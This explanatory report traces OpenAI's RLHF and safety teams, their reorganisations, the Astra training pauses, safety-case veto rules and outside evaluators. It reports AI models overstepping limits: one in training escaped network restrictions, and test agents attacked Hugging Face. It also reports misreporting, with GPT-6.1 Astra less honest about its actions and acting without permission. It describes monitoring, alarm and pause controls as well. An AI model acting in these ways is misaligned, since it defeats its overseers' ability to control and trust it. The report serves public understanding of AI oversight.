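Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of a test right, and the large one gets 90 percent after training on correct labels. If the large model gets 75 percent after training on the small one's labels, it has recovered half the gap. The researchers typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tests. They raised the share recovered to nearly 80 percent by adding a term to the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident even when it disagreed with the labels.

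They also tried the method on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, where the large model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This is the most important result for RLHF, and it is discouraging because it suggests that a reward model trained by a weak judge will not be much better than the judge. The alignment researchers were running these experiments on ChatGPT's data a year after the ChatGPT team had borrowed the alignment team's InstructGPT data in 2022. There is no public sign that weak-to-strong training went into a product.

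CriticGPT did go back toward production. Nat McAleese, Rai Michael Pokorny and colleagues described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had just found it. Critiques could then be judged partly by whether they caught a known bug. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons between critiques, then trained the critic against it, so CriticGPT was itself a product of RLHF.

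CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless. OpenAI announced that it was starting to build similar models into the process labelers use to judge ChatGPT's answers. Leike, the last author of the CriticGPT paper, had left OpenAI a month before it came out.

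### The promise of 20 percent

CriticGPT came out of Superalignment, the team OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Leike and Sutskever to work out how to control systems smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date". People often shorten this to 20 percent of the company's compute, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, but the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power then tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total.

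Even so, OpenAI apparently did not deliver it. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to getting 20 percent and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute the report.

Leike's public account broadly agrees with this. When he resigned that month, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about its priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*). Sutskever had announced his departure a few days earlier. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research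 groups.

Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. In a longer post, Altman and Brockman argued that OpenAI had laid the foundations for deploying AI safely, and said they would accept later releases if models took longer to meet its safety standards. Their post dealt more with testing and releases than with the complaint about computers.

The promise mattered because the team's work had become much more expensive since the Atari experiments of 2017. Supervising GPT-4 with a weaker model meant fine-tuning GPT-4 repeatedly, on processors that OpenAI could also use for its product. Superalignment had no authority to delay a release or a training run to get the budget it had been promised.

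### Where the authors went

As far as is publicly known, none of the people who led OpenAI's RLHF projects between 2017 and the launch of ChatGPT still works there:

| Person | Part in RLHF at OpenAI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Managed the 2017 project | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led the 2017 and summarization projects | Founded the Alignment Research Center; joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
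| Geoffrey Irving | Started the language-model team | DeepMind, then the UK government's AI safety institute |
| Ryan Lowe | Co-led InstructGPT | Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit |
| Jan Leike | Co-led InstructGPT | Anthropic, from May 2024 |
| John Schulman | Led the ChatGPT model team | Anthropic in 2024, then Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 |
| Jacob Hilton | Co-led WebGPT | Alignment Research Center |

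Not everyone in the table moved from safety to commercial work. Leike went to a competitor to continue Superalignment's line of research, and Christiano and Irving went to government institutes that test companies' models. Daniel Ziegler, listed first on the 2019 language paper, went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

OpenAI does not publish a staff list, so it is hard to tell how many of the less prominent authors remain. Sandhini Agarwal, an InstructGPT author who later led safety teams, stayed until July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Brockman, who now runs the ChatGPT business, is probably the most senior person still there with a connection to the early work. The InstructGPT authors thanked him for help with infrastructure.

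Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the wider group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16 by August. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on whose work he considered AGI safety. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest.

### What the mission alignment team was

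In September 2024 Altman created a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, and news outlets disagreed about what kind of team it had been. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, says the team was created to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI on making systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds much more like technical research. The Next Web and Gizmodo both treat the team as the successor to Superalignment.

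Platformer's description is probably the most accurate. The mission alignment team had seven employees, who all moved to other teams, and Achiam became "chief futurist". Superalignment had been a research group with a claim on a large share of OpenAI's processors, and the company had broken it up four months before the mission alignment team existed. OpenAI also had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, who kept that job when the team closed. So closing the team probably left OpenAI with fewer people whose job was to ask whether it was living up to its mission, but it did not end the company's alignment research.

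OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, another advisory group, had closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI.

### Safety moves under research

Safety Systems, which is responsible for the safety of OpenAI's deployed models, outlasted all of these teams. Johannes Heidecke, who had worked on refusals for GPT-4, took charge in 2024. In July 2026 Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Wired saw the memo, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) repeats its main passages.

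Glaese's promotion put safety under someone who had trained models on human feedback herself. At DeepMind, she was the first author of the paper on Sparrow, the chatbot that Irving's project trained with RLHF.

Chen's argument for the change was mostly about speed. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In a statement to Wired, he added that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Safety staff who see a model only when it is finished can ask for a filter or a delay, but they can no longer change the reward.

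The Next Web reports that critics think a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint points out that Glaese reports to Chen, the head of research. Post-training also reports to Chen, so the people who train a model and the people who check it now answer to the same executive.

Closer integration might well have brought OpenAI's research on emotional reliance into the checks before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It would have helped the expert testers less, because the company heard their doubts and launched anyway. Chen's reform makes it more likely that someone knows about a problem in time, but it gives that person no more power to stop the launch, and may give them less if their manager is judged on how fast models come out.

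Even after the July change, the teams in charge of alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization, according to Wired reporting that Axios cited in August.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The team's first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in mid-2024. According to Obsolete, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him that July and later stepped down without the company announcing it. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026.

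The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), first published as a summary of that report, now opens with OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Both sides describe much the same arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks, such as cyber and biological ones, and according to OpenAI they all report to Jain. Scandinaro now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. Apart from the word "disbanded", the two sides mainly dispute whether several specialists with a common manager still count as a team. OpenAI can reasonably say that the work continues, but it no longer has one person whose whole job is to run the assessment of catastrophic risk, since Jain also runs the rest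 of safety.

The Next Web makes a fair argument for splitting the work. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on what they find. The argument against splitting it is that risks can combine. A model that is good at both hacking and hiding its reasoning is more worrying than either specialist would conclude alone, so someone has to put their findings together.

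Madry returned in October to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on how safety risks should affect OpenAI's strategy, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He had left in May to work on making AI more useful. In the same month, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken.

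### The power to stop a training run

In April 2025, OpenAI's rules did not give safety staff the final say on any decision, so reporting lines still mattered. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. Only models that reach the Framework's highest risk level, Critical, must have safeguards during development as well as at release.

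OpenAI's models reached that point in 2026. In July, agents in one of its security tests attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and by August OpenAI thought its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. In August, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy while it secured its research systems. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check the model's behavior and whether the safeguards worked.

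Much other work stopped as well, because researchers could not use the most capable models with certain tools until they had moved their experiments to more secure systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those systems first.

The more lasting change was a rule for responding to alarms. Automated systems now monitor what models do during reinforcement learning with tools, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspected problem. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers.

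After their 2019 training run with the reversed sign, Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's cord for stopping the production line. OpenAI has now built one for its own staff rather than labelers. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a project's researchers have not built in a way to shut down their model.

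On September 20 a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that this model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission.

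OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but with GPT-6.1 Astra it let the results of alignment tests outweigh the launch schedule, and its head of safety explained the decision in public. The company kept the base model and hoped to put it through more reinforcement learning, which implies that it thought post-training was at fault. But Jain's interview does not establish that the decision was hers, and Altman said on television that it was a normal product choice because users would not have liked the model.

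### Safety cases

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a standing rule that developers must produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI hopes these documents will become safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument that aircraft manufacturers and nuclear plants must make to show that their systems are safe enough to operate. It calls this goal an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

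A safety case would have to cover how the model is trained, how its sandbox (the closed system it runs in) is secured, and how staff monitor it. The training part would include the reward. Developers would check the tasks for flaws that a model could exploit for a high score, and adjust the graders to penalize attempts to exploit them. As in deliberative alignment, graders would not see the model's written reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment.

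The most important part is the procedure for approving a run, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
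4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses all the runs it affects.

The senior leader in charge of a run is also responsible for its safety case, and this counts in their performance review. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

On paper, this gives the head of safety more power over RLHF's successors than the alignment team ever had over RLHF in a product. Under the Preparedness Framework, leaders could reject safety staff's recommendations, but here one refusal stops the run.

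The veto may be weaker in practice than it looks. The head of safety reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, and both Glaese and Chen are responsible for research. It is hard to repeatedly use a veto against the people who decide on your promotion and budget. Glaese's title covers research and safety, so she could plausibly fill either role, and the check would be even less independent if she filled the safety one. OpenAI said it was in the process of adopting the guidelines, and nobody outside the company has reported that the head of safety used the veto to stop a run.

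By November the company was describing safety cases as already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review after training before employees use it, and again before public release. These judgments "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee, a wording that leaves the company considerable discretion. The post is firmer about training, which OpenAI now wants to do without a live internet connection.

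### Letting outsiders look

Outside assessors could provide some of the independence that safety staff lack if they depend on the goodwill of research leaders. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.

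Some of the people who left OpenAI have ties to the groups involved in the outside checks. METR began as a project at Christiano's Alignment Research Center under Beth Barnes, who had worked with him at OpenAI and helped suggest WebGPT. OpenAI also ran a pilot that brought in researchers from Redwood, which Ziegler had joined.

In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with employee-like access. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of this, because they are short pilots that don't include access to the company's internal chat or check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, but it can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another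 way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Former safety staff were among the critics. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into leaks. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, gives both accounts. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and it did not fire them for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

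Outsiders cannot judge the firings, but the disagreement before them was about what safety staff can influence. Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, a decision about a model's design that comes before any reward or safety case. Korbak had argued that METR needed more access to investigate the July attack, while Glaese, the executive in charge of safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property. Glaese was therefore responsible for safety while also protecting the company's research secrets, a conflict that critics of the July merger would have expected. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns.

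OpenAI's leaders have since moved closer to Balesni's view on readable reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that Altman and Brockman had proposed requiring companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the lowest of these levels, they want the test to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They left open who would enforce the requirement.
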